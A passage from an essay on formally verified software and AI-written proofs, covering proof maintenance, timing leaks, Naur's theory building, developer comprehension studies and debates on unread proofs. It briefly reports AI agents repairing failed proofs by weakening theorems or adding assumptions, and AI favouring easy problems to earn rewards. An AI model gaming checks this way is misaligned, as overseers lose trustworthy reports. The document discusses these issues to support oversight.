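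This is why a program can lose noninterference even when people verify it in the usual way, by proving that it does only what a more abstract description allows. Any property that holds for each allowed run separately carries over to the program, but noninterference may not, because the program can use a secret to decide which allowed run to follow.

One solution is to write a specification that leaves the program no choice. If it requires customers with the same surname to keep their original order, then $k = 1$ and the limit is zero bits. The proofs of seL4's confidentiality leave no choice in anything that another program can observe. But developers often leave details open so that they can improve the program later. Conoly and colleagues allow some choices but restrict what those choices may depend on. For example, their compiler may place a temporary array anywhere in memory, but the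 address may depend only on information that the program has already leaked.

A simpler precaution for code that nobody has read is to keep secrets away from programs that don't need them. A sorting program that can't access the encryption key can't encode the key in the order of the customers.

### Who thinks of the next channel?

Defenders of verification can reply that proofs can rule out all of these leaks. Once researchers understood timing attacks, they defined the constant-time property and proved that programs satisfy it and compilers preserve it. After Spectre they extended the definition, and *Triosecuris* (2026) describes a verified defence against a variant in which the attacker misdirects the processor's jumps. This work shows that formal methods can deal with more than a program's outputs.

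Someone has to think of a channel before a proof can rule it out. *Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates* (Adjonyo, Bardin and colleagues, 2025) lists several leaks that the usual definition of constant time misses. On many processors, division takes longer for some numbers than for others, and the KyberSlash attack exploited this in widely used encryption software. Some secrets also make a processor run slightly hotter. It may then slow down to cool off, and an attacker can measure the delay. A program with a valid proof of constant time could still leak in both ways.

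Time protection is better than adding channels to the model one at a time, because it removes shared state without anyone having to work out how an attacker might use it. It still relies on the processor's designers to ensure the instruction for clearing internal state clears all of it. Buckley and colleagues exclude physical channels such as heat, power use and sound, which generally require the attacker to be nearby.

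Measurement can find leaks that nobody has modelled. Adjonyo and colleagues combined tools that look for branches and memory addresses that depend on secrets with tools that time a program on real hardware and test whether the times depend on the key. They examined 302 versions of 15 proposed digital signature schemes and reported 26 problems, of which the developers had fixed five. Timing tests cannot prove that a program is free of leaks or show where in the code a leak is. But they can detect a leak without a theory of how it arises, so they are worth running even on a program with a proof of constant time.

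## Can people extend or repair work they do not understand?

A proof covers one version of a program. If someone changes the code, the guarantee lapses until the checker accepts a proof about the new version, which is why Bhargavan calls formal proofs "living artifacts". The requirement can also change, as can the libraries and tools the work relies on.

Suppose a team has verified insertion sort against the full specification, with its conditions on both the order and the contents of the output. One morning the proof fails. Several events could have caused this:

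| What happened | What has to change |
|---|---|
| Someone replaced insertion sort with a faster method | The proof, which relied on inserting one element at a time |
| Someone reversed a comparison by mistake | The code |
| Users asked for each number to appear only once, and someone changed the code | The specification, and then the proof |
| A new version of the library renamed a lemma | One line of the proof |

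The checker reports much the same thing each time, that some step of the proof no longer works. An AI can narrow down the cause. If it finds a new proof, the code still meets the specification. If it finds that the program now turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3, no valid proof exists, so either the code or the specification has to change. To choose between them, someone has to know what the users want. If they want repeated numbers removed, the condition on the number of times $x$ occurs becomes

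$$\mathrm{count}(x, \mathrm{sort}(u)) = \min(1,\, \mathrm{count}(x, u))$$

There may also be no warning that a program needs to change. If the users change their minds and nobody edits the specification, the program will keep passing a check against the old requirement.

### Maintaining seL4's proofs

seL4's first proof was more than twenty times as long as its code, so changing the code usually meant changing a good deal of proof. Gerwin Klein and colleagues gave an example when they described the project in 2009. They had added a feature called reply capabilities, each of which lets a program answer one message and then disappears. The change affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify.

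It took so long because the existing proofs relied on invariants, facts that remain true whatever the system does. Several described how programs gain and lose permissions, and the new feature violated some of these invariants. The team had to find replacements and prove that the rest of the system preserved them. The later attempt to add time protection also broke hundreds of proofs.

Proof repair tools automate some of this work. Ordinary tactics already handle small changes, because a command such as "simplify both sides" recomputes its steps on each run. Pumpkin Pi, a tool for Rocq that Talia Ringer and colleagues published in 2021, handles changes to data types, such as a switch from unary to binary numbers. It uses functions that convert between the two forms, and a proof that converting a number there and back leaves it unchanged, to rewrite the old proof terms for the new type. It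 then suggests tactics that would produce the new terms. This works only if the two types carry the same information. It would not help with the request to remove repeated numbers, which changes the theorem.

Language models can do more, since they can look for a new argument. When Lean and its library moved to newer versions, about a fifth of the files in the Fermat proof needed individual repair. This sort of repair suits AI very well because the statement of the theorem stays the same and any proof that Lean accepts will do.

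### Naur's theory of programming

A program is harder to modify when its behaviour has to change. In *Programming as Theory Building*, the computer scientist Naur (1985) argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of the program, which he called their theory. A programmer who has the theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the world, justify how it is written, and see how best to change it. Naur ranked this theory above the code, the documentation and the specification.

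In Naur's main example, one team (group A) had written a compiler, and another (group B) wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. Group B had the annotated code, extensive design notes, and advice from group A. Even so, in several major cases group B proposed patches that ignored facilities already in the compiler and would have destroyed its simplicity. Group A spotted the problem at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the compiler without group A's help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but the many additions had made it ineffective.

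Formal verification would not have prevented this. Naur points out that programmers can usually make a change in many correct ways, some of which fit the program's design while others are patches. Either kind can be proved to produce correct output, but a patch makes the next change harder.

Naur called a program dead once the team that held its theory had broken up. A dead program can still run and give useful results, and people discover it is dead only when they need to change it. Naur thought nobody could recover the theory from the documents alone, and advised a new team to throw the old code away and solve the problem afresh.

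Naur's claim that this is strictly impossible goes too far. His evidence is a few cases from his own experience or from colleagues. His argument depends on the claim that programmers have to recognise similarities between new demands and old ones, and that nobody could express these similarities as rules, much as people recognise faces or tunes. Computers now recognise faces and tunes without anyone having written down the rules, so this is no longer a reason to think that only a person could hold the theory of a program.

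*Knowledge as Code* (2026) reverses Naur's view. It argues that because coding agents remember nothing between sessions, the theory must be kept outside them, preferably in the code, where people can inspect it and machines can verify it. This is a good reason to write more of the theory down, but it does not show that people have done so. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build AI agents for software work. One explained that some knowledge passes only by word of mouth. A developer can ask a colleague why the code looks as it does, but the model "has no way to ask". In the accompanying survey of 80 practitioners, 83.8% thought it effective to write recurring knowledge of this kind into the agent's instructions.

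### Cohn on choosing the next question

Cohn (2026) makes a related argument about mathematics in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*. Programmers use "technical debt" for the extra work they will face later because of shortcuts they take now. Cohn values understanding for its own sake, but also thinks people need it to get useful answers. People who lack the relevant understanding can't work out what they need to know, so if they ask mathematicians for an answer without the reasons, they are likely to ask the wrong question.

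One example is the sphere-packing problem, which asks how densely equal spheres can fill a space. Cohn tried for years to solve it in eight dimensions before Maryna Viazovska succeeded. Soon afterwards Cohn, Viazovska and three others adapted her method to 24 dimensions. They had good reason to try 24, because earlier calculations by Cohn and Noam Elkies suggested that this approach would give the exact answer there but not in most other dimensions. Someone who knew only that the eight-dimensional theorem was true might have had no reason to try 24 dimensions rather than nine.

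An AI that understood the method could have suggested 24 dimensions itself. This weakens Cohn's argument, because a good next question could come from an AI's understanding rather than a person's. But people would still have to choose among the AI's suggestions, and they would find it hard to choose well if they knew nothing about the methods.

Cohn also writes that AI's solutions are often cryptic and full of unnecessary calculation, even when they are correct and contain important new ideas. Human work often starts out this way too, but mathematicians try hard to clean it up before anyone else has to use it. They get less credit for cleaning up somebody else's discovery, so it may be a long time before anyone cleans up AI-written proofs.

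### Shortening a proof

Formal proofs have the same problem. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) cites Terence Tao's observation that agents write much longer proofs than a person would and rarely work out on their own how to reorganise them to make them readable.

The Fermat proof shows how much work can remain after a proof passes the machine check. Anthropic acknowledges that the proof is not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept. It is about five times as long as Mathlib, which Hales reports has nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 700 contributors. About 2.5 million of the proof's 13 million lines are generated boilerplate. It has about 533,000 supporting lemmas, each belonging to a single proof file, so a mathematician who needed one elsewhere would have to find it and move it somewhere more suitable.

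People can shorten such proofs, though. In March 2026 the company Math Inc. announced an AI-written Lean proof of the 24-dimensional sphere-packing theorem, about 500,000 lines long. "Golfing", Lean users' term for shortening code, later reduced it to about 200,000 lines.

This example also shows how a checker helps with maintenance. Someone who removes a step from an ordinary written proof has to make sure that no later step relies on it. In Lean, they can delete the step and rerun the check. If the final theorem still passes and its statement is unchanged, the deletion did not break the proof.

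Shortening a proof does not always make it clearer, because one powerful tactic can replace twenty readable steps, and 200,000 lines is still far more than most people will read. A good outline of the argument would probably help someone who wants to extend the theorem more than shortening the proof further.

### What developers know about AI-written code

Several recent experiments have tested how well people understand code that an AI helped them write. In Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, 35 students, academics and professional developers each wrote one short piece of Java alone and another with a chatbot. For a third task they read only the description. The experimenters then planted errors in both pieces of the participant's code and in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked the participant to find them:

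| Code | Errors found | Average time spent looking |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with the chatbot | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

Participants took about 42 seconds to find each error in chatbot-assisted code and 32 in their own, after adjustment for experience and other factors. The difference was barely statistically significant. The chatbot had saved them about ten minutes of programming, far more than the extra half minute they spent looking for errors. On tasks this small, weaker understanding adds little time, though missing more errors could matter a good deal. The chatbot was a fairly small model. Participants also saw the code again within the same session, so the experiment can't show what they would have remembered a year later.

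Coding agents leave people with less to do than chatbots do. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer science students build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Half used an agent that edited their files. The others used a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent users finished faster and met more of the requirements. But when asked about their own code without looking at it, they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower than the chatbot users, a large difference.

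Everyone then had to extend their program without the agent, adding a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button. Students who had used the agent did slightly better, even though they understood their code less well. Balepur and colleagues explain that these students started from better programs. Among students whose first versions had worked equally well, those who had used the agent did worse. This comparison is less reliable than the original one because the agent affected how well the first versions worked, so the students being compared may have differed in ability. Still, the explanation is plausible, and it suggests that good code can make up for some lack of understanding.

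*Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) found that GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, helped people change an existing program faster without improving their understanding of it. One participant passed all 13 tests but scored 5 out of 13 on comprehension.

The best evidence on the other side is an experiment reported in *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) with 151 people, 95% of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a web application, with or without AI. New participants then extended that code without AI. They took about as long, and produced code of about the same quality, whether or not the earlier developer had used AI.

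This is reassuring about the code itself, at least as AI assistants wrote it in late 2024, before coding agents were common. It does not test Naur's claim, because everyone who made the later changes was working on code someone else had developed, so none of them started with its theory. A test would have required some of the original developers to extend their own work.

In companies that use agents heavily, the volume of code is itself a problem. One person interviewed by Lyu and colleagues recalled that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, so people had started to give up reading them. Lyu and colleagues call the result "comprehension debt", meaning that teams accept code before they can explain it or change it safely. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), a review of 76 sources from practitioners, reports similar complaints about maintenance and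 the loss of shared knowledge. It also finds that practitioners see AI as both a cause and a possible remedy.

None of these experiments used formally verified code, so they are only limited evidence against machine checking. A verifier with a full specification would catch the errors that Oertel and colleagues planted, such as numbers off by one and reversed conditions. If a machine finds them every time, it matters much less that people find only 80%.

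### Letting AI do the repairs

Defenders of machine checking can therefore accept this evidence and still deny that people need to understand the code. On their view, a person who wants a change states the new requirement. An AI then rewrites the code, repairs the proof and runs the check, which fails if the new code breaks anything the specification covers. This extends Miranda's division of labour from checking work to changing it.

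In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) explains that a paper of more than 100 pages on differential equations typically has five or six largely separate parts, which must all fit together at the end. Mathematicians already use Lean to verify each part as a "checkpoint", so they can take bigger risks with the rest. Taylor needed only about ten hours of classes to learn to check that the formal versions of these papers were right. That is encouraging, although Taylor had the great advantage of already understanding the mathematics.

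AI has also made it more practical to follow Naur's advice to replace a dead program instead of reviving it, which used to mean writing the whole program again by hand. One practitioner in the study by Lyu and colleagues proposes doing this routinely, by keeping the specifications and tests and generating new code whenever needed. In the survey, 67.1% rated this approach effective, compared with 53.9% for handing existing code back to an AI to repair. These are opinions, mostly about software that has tests but no proofs. The approach should suit verified programs better, because their specifications cover every input.

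People may also be able to acquire understanding when they need it. An AI can explain a program to them, and if the explanation includes a precise claim, such as "this function never receives an empty list", they can ask for a proof of it. The programmers Naur described could not check their colleagues' explanations this way.

### When the AI can't help

If the AI becomes unavailable, verified software keeps running, and its proof remains valid for the version in use. Urgent changes are harder, because nobody is going to repair the enormous proof about xv6 by hand. But a programmer can read the system's short core code, fix a security hole and run the system without a complete proof until the AI is available again. This is possible only if the code is readable and someone on the team can read it. It therefore makes sense to require readable code for programs that must stay in service, even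 if nobody ever looks at the proof.

People who depend on AI do not have to depend on a single model. Lyu and colleagues found that a supplier's update to its model could change how a system behaved even when the system's developers had changed nothing. A proof checker makes it easier to switch models, because repairs from an unfamiliar model have to pass the same check.

The AI may also try and fail. Six of the participants in the experiment by Oertel and colleagues described getting stuck in a loop of pasting error messages into an AI and getting back code that still didn't work. When the AI fails to find a proof, the person does not know whether one exists. The new code may violate the specification in some rare case, or it may be correct but hard to prove correct. If the AI finds neither a proof nor a counterexample, someone has to decide whether to abandon the change, ask for a weaker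 guarantee or run the code unproved. That person needs to know what else relies on the guarantee.

Failures like this may become more common as patches accumulate. One developer whom Lyu and colleagues interviewed complained that agents add "if" statements to large blocks of code and avoid changing the structure, even when the agents wrote the code themselves. The programmers who took over the compiler in Naur's example did much the same. If a program is verified, an AI can reorganise it with much less risk of breaking something than if it is unverified. But someone has to ask for this, and people who never read the code may not notice that it needs reorganising.

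An untrusted AI may repair a failed proof by weakening the theorem or adding an assumption, which is often the easiest way and which the agents in the MIP\*=RE project sometimes did. The overseer can prevent this by taking the same precautions as with a new proof, such as keeping the specification where the AI can't edit it and, in Lean, running Comparator.

Checking a program against its specification does not cover behavior the specification leaves out. Suppose a program sorts customers by surname and has always kept those with the same surname in the order they joined. The specification doesn't require this, but the billing department relies on it. A newly generated version may order those customers differently and still pass. Regenerating the program can change every such detail at once, which makes it riskier than a small repair.

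### Changing the specification

The greatest difficulty comes when the specification itself has to change. Farchi's banking program eventually required that the person making a payment own the account. Suppose the bank now wants accountants to be able to pay their clients' bills. The old condition forbids this, so the proof fails as soon as someone adds the feature. With $p$ for the person paying and $a$ for the account, the right repair is to replace

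$$\mathrm{owner}(a) = p \qquad\text{with}\qquad \mathrm{owner}(a) = p \;\lor\; p \in \mathrm{authorised}(a)$$

where $\mathrm{authorised}(a)$ is the set of people whom the owner has allowed to pay from the account. Deleting the condition would also make the proof pass, and accountants could then pay their clients' bills, but so could everyone else. The old specification can't protect against this mistake, because it is the thing being changed.

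Someone must know what the condition was for in order to choose the right repair. This knowledge is part of what Naur meant by a theory, but it concerns the specification and how the bank works. A person could have it without knowing how the code carries out a transfer, which supports Miranda's view that people can concentrate on the statement and leave the rest to the machine.

It also means reading the specification is not enough, because a formula doesn't include the reason for each of its conditions. Teams can record the reasons alongside the formula, which would help an AI as much as a new employee. Lyu and colleagues' interviews suggest that much will still go unrecorded, so a bank that lets AI maintain its software should keep people who remember why the rules are there.

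## What does reading a proof give that checking it does not?

A bank needs people who know the reasons behind its rules. In mathematics, the reasons behind a theorem are mostly in its proof, and people have argued since the 1970s about what a proof is worth if nobody reads it. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) argued that an unread proof did not even give people a good reason to believe the result.

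"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" describes how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. Someone explains a new proof to a colleague at a blackboard. If the colleague finds it convincing, the author writes it up, referees read it and a journal publishes it. Readers then put the argument in their own words, look for other proofs, generalise the theorem and use it elsewhere. Any of these stages can reveal a mistake. In 1879, for example, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. It was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw.

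Proofs about programs get no such attention because they are long, shallow and dull, and a proof about one program rarely helps with another. De Millo and colleagues concluded that people could only accept these proofs blindly or not at all, so verification was bound to fail. They also predicted that a verifier would never report success on a real program, because every large program has some fault.

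### Maurer's sorting program

Several computer scientists replied in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). Leslie Lamport objected that a theorem either follows from its axioms or doesn't, and that a vote can't decide which. W. D. Maurer compared a verifier to a compiler, whose output nobody reads either. Kleppmann made the same comparison in 2025.

Maurer also had a counterexample to the claim that nobody gets excited about a proof of a program. A colleague could not work out why a program for sorting 100 numbers always stops. The program compares two neighbouring numbers. If they are in order, it moves one place to the right. If not, it swaps them and moves one place to the left, or to the right if it is already at the left end. It stops when it reaches the right end, but since it moves both ways, it is not obvious that it always gets there. Maurer thought of the answer a mile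 down the interstate and turned back to tell the colleague.

The answer is to count all the pairs of numbers in the wrong order, whether or not they are neighbours. Write $U$ for this count and $i$ for the program's position. Maurer's proof uses the quantity

$$2U - i + 99$$

which is never negative when the program makes a comparison, and which is smaller at each comparison than at the one before. A move to the right without a swap raises $i$ by 1, so the quantity falls by 1. A swap lowers $U$ by 1, which takes off 2, and the move to the left adds back only 1. At the left end, a swap and a move to the right take off 3. A whole number can't keep falling without becoming negative, so the program must stop.

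If a machine had checked a proof of this and nobody had read it, the colleague would have learned only that the program stops. Maurer's proof also shows how long it can take. A list of $n$ numbers has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the same quantity, with $n-1$ in place of 99, starts at no more than

$$2\cdot\frac{n(n-1)}{2} - 1 + (n-1) \;=\; n^2 - 2$$

and the program makes fewer than $n^2$ comparisons. Someone could state this limit as a separate theorem and have a machine check that too. The same goes for any other precise fact that a reader finds in a proof. But somebody has to think of the theorem first, and reading proofs is one of the main ways in which people do.

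In their response to the letters, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis pointed out that Maurer's program was 11 lines long and interesting, and doubted that anyone would think so hard about part of an accounting package. They also complained that nobody had objective evidence that verification worked as well as ordinary testing.

In "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right that nobody would read long proofs about programs. Nobody has read the enormous proof about xv6, for example. But they were wrong that unread proofs can't justify confidence. Csmith, a tool that tests compilers on random programs, supplied the kind of evidence they had asked for when it found bugs in the optimisations of ten other compilers but none in CompCert's, which had been proved correct.

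The social process that De Millo and colleagues described in 1979 has largely moved to the checker. People spent the summer of 2026 attacking Lean's kernel, and the repairs benefited everyone who uses it. People can therefore have confidence in a proof that nobody has read, because many of them have tried to break the checker. But one of the 1979 objections has become more serious. De Millo and colleagues argued that a proof of correctness has value only if people derive the program and its specification independently, and now the same AI often writes both.

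### Fetzer and the physical machine

In *Program verification*, the philosopher James Fetzer (1988) argued that logic can establish facts about an abstract algorithm but not about a program running on a computer, which is a physical process. Wires can break and chips can overheat even when the algorithm has been proved correct. He concluded that verification as a complete guarantee of a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

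In *Editorial Process Verification*, a furious letter, ten verification researchers replied that nobody had promised an absolute guarantee (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). That is not quite fair to Fetzer, because Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, wrote that deduction from a program's text can in principle reveal all the consequences of executing it (quoted by the logician Barwise, 1989, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*).

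Barwise gives a better answer, which is that all applied mathematics proves theorems about a model, and the theorems hold for the real thing only as far as the model fits it. Nobody can prove that the fit is good, but strong evidence for it can justify confidence without certainty. Computers are one of the easier cases because people design them and know fairly well how they work.

The gap between model and machine has caused real errors, such as one in CompCert, whose model omitted a PowerPC size limit. Testing is the obvious way to look for such errors. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, says that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who wants to give up testing altogether. Gerwin Klein told Paulson that the seL4 team still tests, among other things, the code that the proofs assume to be correct, the system's speed, and whether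 its interface does what people intended.

Testing has the opposite weakness, since it can miss failures that occur only under rare conditions. Paulson compares a computer to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. No test drive would reveal that flaw, but a proof would cover it if the mathematical model included leaves.

Fetzer's argument also gives no reason to prefer reading a program to checking it, because a reader who concludes that the program works is reasoning about an imagined machine too, usually a much cruder one than the formal model.

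### A single bit

DeMillo and Lipton returned to the subject in November 2026, a month after OpenAI released its 722 papers, with three arguments against relying on machine-checked proofs. The definitions may be wrong, the checker may be wrong, and a proof that people can't read is useless even if everything else is right. The second argument is weakened by the fact that people can recheck every stored proof after repairing a bug in the checker.

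For definitions, their example is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces. If $V$, $E$ and $F$ are the numbers of corners, edges and faces, then

$$V - E + F = 2$$

A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a square picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cube-shaped cavity inside it gives 4. Euler took for granted that a solid has no holes or cavities, and mathematicians needed more than a century to settle on a definition that excludes such cases.

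This example is less damaging to machine checking than DeMillo and Lipton suppose. If someone wrote a definition that admitted picture frames, the formula would be false, and a sound kernel would accept no proof of it. The failure would have exposed Euler's oversight much sooner. What the kernel could not do is decide how to respond. The easy response is to exclude the picture frame. Mathematicians who instead asked why it gives 0 found a better theorem, that a one-piece solid with $g$ holes through it and no cavities satisfies

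$$V - E + F = 2 - 2g$$

provided that no face has a hole in it. For the picture frame, $g = 1$. They found this by taking the proofs apart to see which steps failed for the exceptions.

DeMillo and Lipton also predict that checkers will always report failure on really interesting theorems. This repeats the 1979 prediction and is equally mistaken, since Lean had accepted a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem three months earlier.

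Their argument about usefulness is much stronger. They say that a machine-checked proof transmits a single bit, "verified" or "not verified". A proof that people can read also gives them a method. A very simple case is the theorem that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. To prove it, put the line $y = mx + c$ into the equation of the circle, $x^2 + y^2 = r^2$:

$$(1 + m^2)\,x^2 + 2mc\,x + c^2 - r^2 = 0$$

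A quadratic equation has at most two solutions, and each gives one point. (Vertical lines need a similar calculation.) Someone who has read this proof can see at once that the same substitution works for other curves. It shows that a line meets any curve whose equation has degree $d$ in at most $d$ points, unless the whole line lies on the curve. Someone who knows only that a computer has verified the theorem about circles has no reason to expect this. Cohn's move from eight dimensions to 24 was a much harder example of extending a proof after reading it.

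Knowing only that a proof is correct can still be very useful. Mathematicians have proved many theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis. DeMillo and Lipton say that nobody goes through the literature removing such conditions, and that the theorems are interesting either way. But AI proved the hypothesis in November, and mathematicians ran the verified kernel con-leche on the proof. Anyone using one of these theorems can now drop the condition without reading the proof.

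Another flaw in the argument is that checking a proof in Lean does not stop anyone from reading it, since the Lean file contains the entire proof. The file may be horrible to read, but so is a badly written proof that nobody has checked. If a mathematician or another AI extracts the idea and explains it well, the theorem has both a verified proof and a readable one.

Some theorems may have no readable proof. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, a reply to the 1979 paper, point out that a short statement can need an enormously long proof. No formula can give an upper limit on the length. If one could, a computer could determine whether any statement has a proof by trying every proof up to the limit, and Church and Turing showed that no computer can do this for every statement. Mathematicians who insist on readable proofs would have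 to do without such theorems. Asperti and colleagues would rather use a computer and accept less elegant mathematics.

DeMillo and Lipton end with a sensible challenge for developers of AI provers to choose one important result, submit it to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and send someone who can explain it and answer questions. The society accepts all reasonable submissions and does not certify that they are correct, so this would be a poor test of whether the result is correct, but it would make a named person answer for the work and risk their reputation, which posting files in a repository does not.

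### Solved problems as a proxy

The idea that mathematics exists to produce understanding long predates the present argument. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes the geometer William Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves."

Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to start a machine-learning company, found one of his favourite theorems easy to prove, and checking it would have confirmed only that easy part. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it easy to state. He never submitted the paper to a journal, but one of the definitions later helped him settle a well-known conjecture, and the language he introduced was used in a 700-page book.

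In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration about AI companies. Tao (2026), one of the 25, posted it as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists describe solving problems as a tool and a proxy for the real goal, conceptual understanding. Solving famous problems used to be a good proxy because it usually required new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying until students could learn them. The medallists fear that AI companies will pursue solutions so fast that nobody simplifies the ideas behind them.

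Tao's slides for *Math 2.0* (2026) explain that this happened to mathematics so early because the subject was unusually convenient for training AI. A computer can check proofs, finding them requires no experiments, and much of the literature is available in digital form. The number of solved problems was a fair measure of progress when proofs were scarce, but Tao considers it harmful to maximise that number now that proofs are abundant. He does not oppose machine checking. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) describes how it lets people split a problem into small pieces, solve them separately and trust the result when they combine them.

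Bessis gives one example of how a correct solution could do harm, even though people can ignore it. He once announced a theorem in a single remark at the end of a conference talk, hoping that a younger mathematician would work out the details. He later realised that by claiming the result he had removed the incentive for anyone else to write it up. Hundreds of AI solutions could have the same effect.

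That is a fault in how mathematicians give credit, and they can change it. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof, we need to better celebrate the rest of it*, proposes rewarding a new and convincing explanation as highly as they used to reward the proof of an open problem. Nuccio (2026), in *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding*, complains that mathematicians have long promoted people for publishing quickly in prestigious journals and given them little credit for trying to understand. If so, the proxy was already flawed before AI companies started using it.

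### Learning by formalising

Nuccio, who helps maintain Mathlib, thinks that formalising mathematics by hand is a way of understanding it. A published argument is often unsuitable for Lean as it stands. It may be less general than it should be, its main idea may be hard to see among the calculations, or it may repeat a step several times with no mention of the common pattern. The person formalising it has to notice these problems and reorganise the argument before writing any code. Nuccio suggests that the finished code is a kind of evidence that somebody has understood the proof.

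The best known example is the Liquid Tensor Experiment. In December 2020 Peter Scholze, another of the medallists who signed the declaration, asked Lean users to check a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen. The proof was so intricate that Scholze still had small doubts about it and suspected nobody else had gone through the details. A group led by Johan Commelin verified the hardest part within six months and finished in July 2022. The proof was correct apart from minor slips.

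When Scholze issued the challenge, he did not really understand why the argument worked. Watching the group formalise it made him realise that its central step turned a difficult problem about real numbers into a more manageable one about whole numbers. So a machine check can lead to understanding as well as certainty, even for the person who wrote the proof.

But Scholze learned this because people did the formalising and discussed it with him as they went. If an AI had returned a finished Lean file after a weekend, he would have learned whether the proof was correct and probably nothing more. So Nuccio argues only for formalising by hand, and says it has very little to do with AI.

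### Lean and the referees

Friedman (2026), in *Human skepticism and formal verification*, believes theorems that Lean has verified but calls this belief "basically an appeal to authority". Friedman borrows an account of proof from the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, in which a prover tries to establish a claim and a sceptic resists until the argument forces them to accept it. Lean automates the sceptic's part, but Friedman thinks people don't know that a theorem is true until they have played that part themselves.

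By that standard, mathematicians know rather little. Most mathematicians who cite a published theorem have not worked through its proof, and rely on the author and a referee or two. Even someone who reads a proof line by line usually accepts the earlier theorems it cites without checking them. Friedman is right that trusting Lean is an appeal to authority, but so is trusting a journal, so it is more useful to compare the two as authorities.

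Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which relied on a large amount of computation, went through both human review and machine checking. Asperti and colleagues recount that referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* worked on it for three years and concluded that they believed it but could not check it thoroughly. Hales then turned to a proof assistant, which checked everything. For a proof like this, the machine is clearly the better authority. It doesn't get tired or skip steps, and anyone with a suitable computer can repeat the check, whereas referees' reports are normally confidential.

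Human readers were also slow to catch mistakes in some much shorter proofs. A proof assistant would have immediately rejected Kempe's argument for the four-colour theorem, and in the 2000s one accepted a correct proof of the theorem.

Referees also judge whether the definitions are the right ones, whether the result is new and whether it is worth publishing, none of which a kernel can do. When people treat a Lean check as a replacement for refereeing, as Friedman suspects OpenAI did, nobody makes these judgements. An overseer can rely on Lean's authority that the proof is valid, but needs another authority, or some knowledge of their own, for everything else.

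### Truth, usefulness and direction

Critics and defenders of machine checking often misunderstand each other because they are asking different questions. Some ask whether a result is true, some whether it is useful, and some whether people would notice if the whole enterprise went wrong. Mathematicians used to address all three questions by reading proofs, so they had little need to separate them.

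De Millo and colleagues describe an American and a Japanese group of topologists who had proved contradictory results. Neither group could find a mistake in the other's proof. A third group then produced a proof that supported the Americans. De Millo and colleagues concluded that, since all the proofs were so ugly, the theorem itself probably needed rethinking. Once someone had formalised the proofs, a proof checker could have shown in an afternoon which group was wrong. But then people would have had little reason to look at the proofs again, and might never have suspected that something was wrong with the theorem.

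Overseers and mathematicians both care whether a result is true, and for long proofs a machine establishes this better than readers do. Sometimes a theorem is useful simply as a fact, and then knowing that it is true is enough. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, observes that people happily use neural networks that beat grandmasters at chess, although nobody can explain what chess insight the networks rely on. Similarly, someone deciding whether to install a verified program needs to know that it meets its specification, but doesn't need a method for writing other programs.

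A proof can supply methods and ideas only if someone reads it. This use of proofs matters greatly to the worth of mathematics, and Thurston and the medallists are mainly defending it. But it is a weak reason to distrust a checked result, because a hospital that runs verified software is no less safe when the proof is uninteresting.

Being able to notice that an enterprise is going wrong is especially important for oversight, and checking individual proofs helps least with it. Every theorem in a collection can be true while the collection gets worse. An AI that earns rewards for solving problems may favour easy problems, or definitions that make problems easy. The medallists' complaint is similar. They accept that the AI's solutions are often correct, but object to what the companies are trying to maximise. Checking the proofs would not have revealed that problem, because each proof passes.

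People can notice such things without reading every proof. Kevin Buzzard found that the Lean code for one of OpenAI's papers covered only a corollary, and comparing the statements was enough to show it. But he could do this because he knows a lot of mathematics. The medallists' declaration points out that mathematicians set their students problems largely to develop their skills. If AI solves those problems first and students stop working on them, fewer people will eventually be able to tell a good definition from a bad one. An overseer can safely leave a particular proof unread, but will need advice from people who have read many others.

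## Can proofs cover AI systems that act in the world?

The proofs so far have been about theorems and programs, but AI systems also make payments, run machines and choose treatments. Someone overseeing such a system wants to know that its actions will not hurt anyone, and that depends on patients, roads and power lines as well as on code. Fetzer's objection about physical machines is harder to answer here because a patient, unlike a computer, was not designed by anyone.

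### Proofs against a stronger adversary

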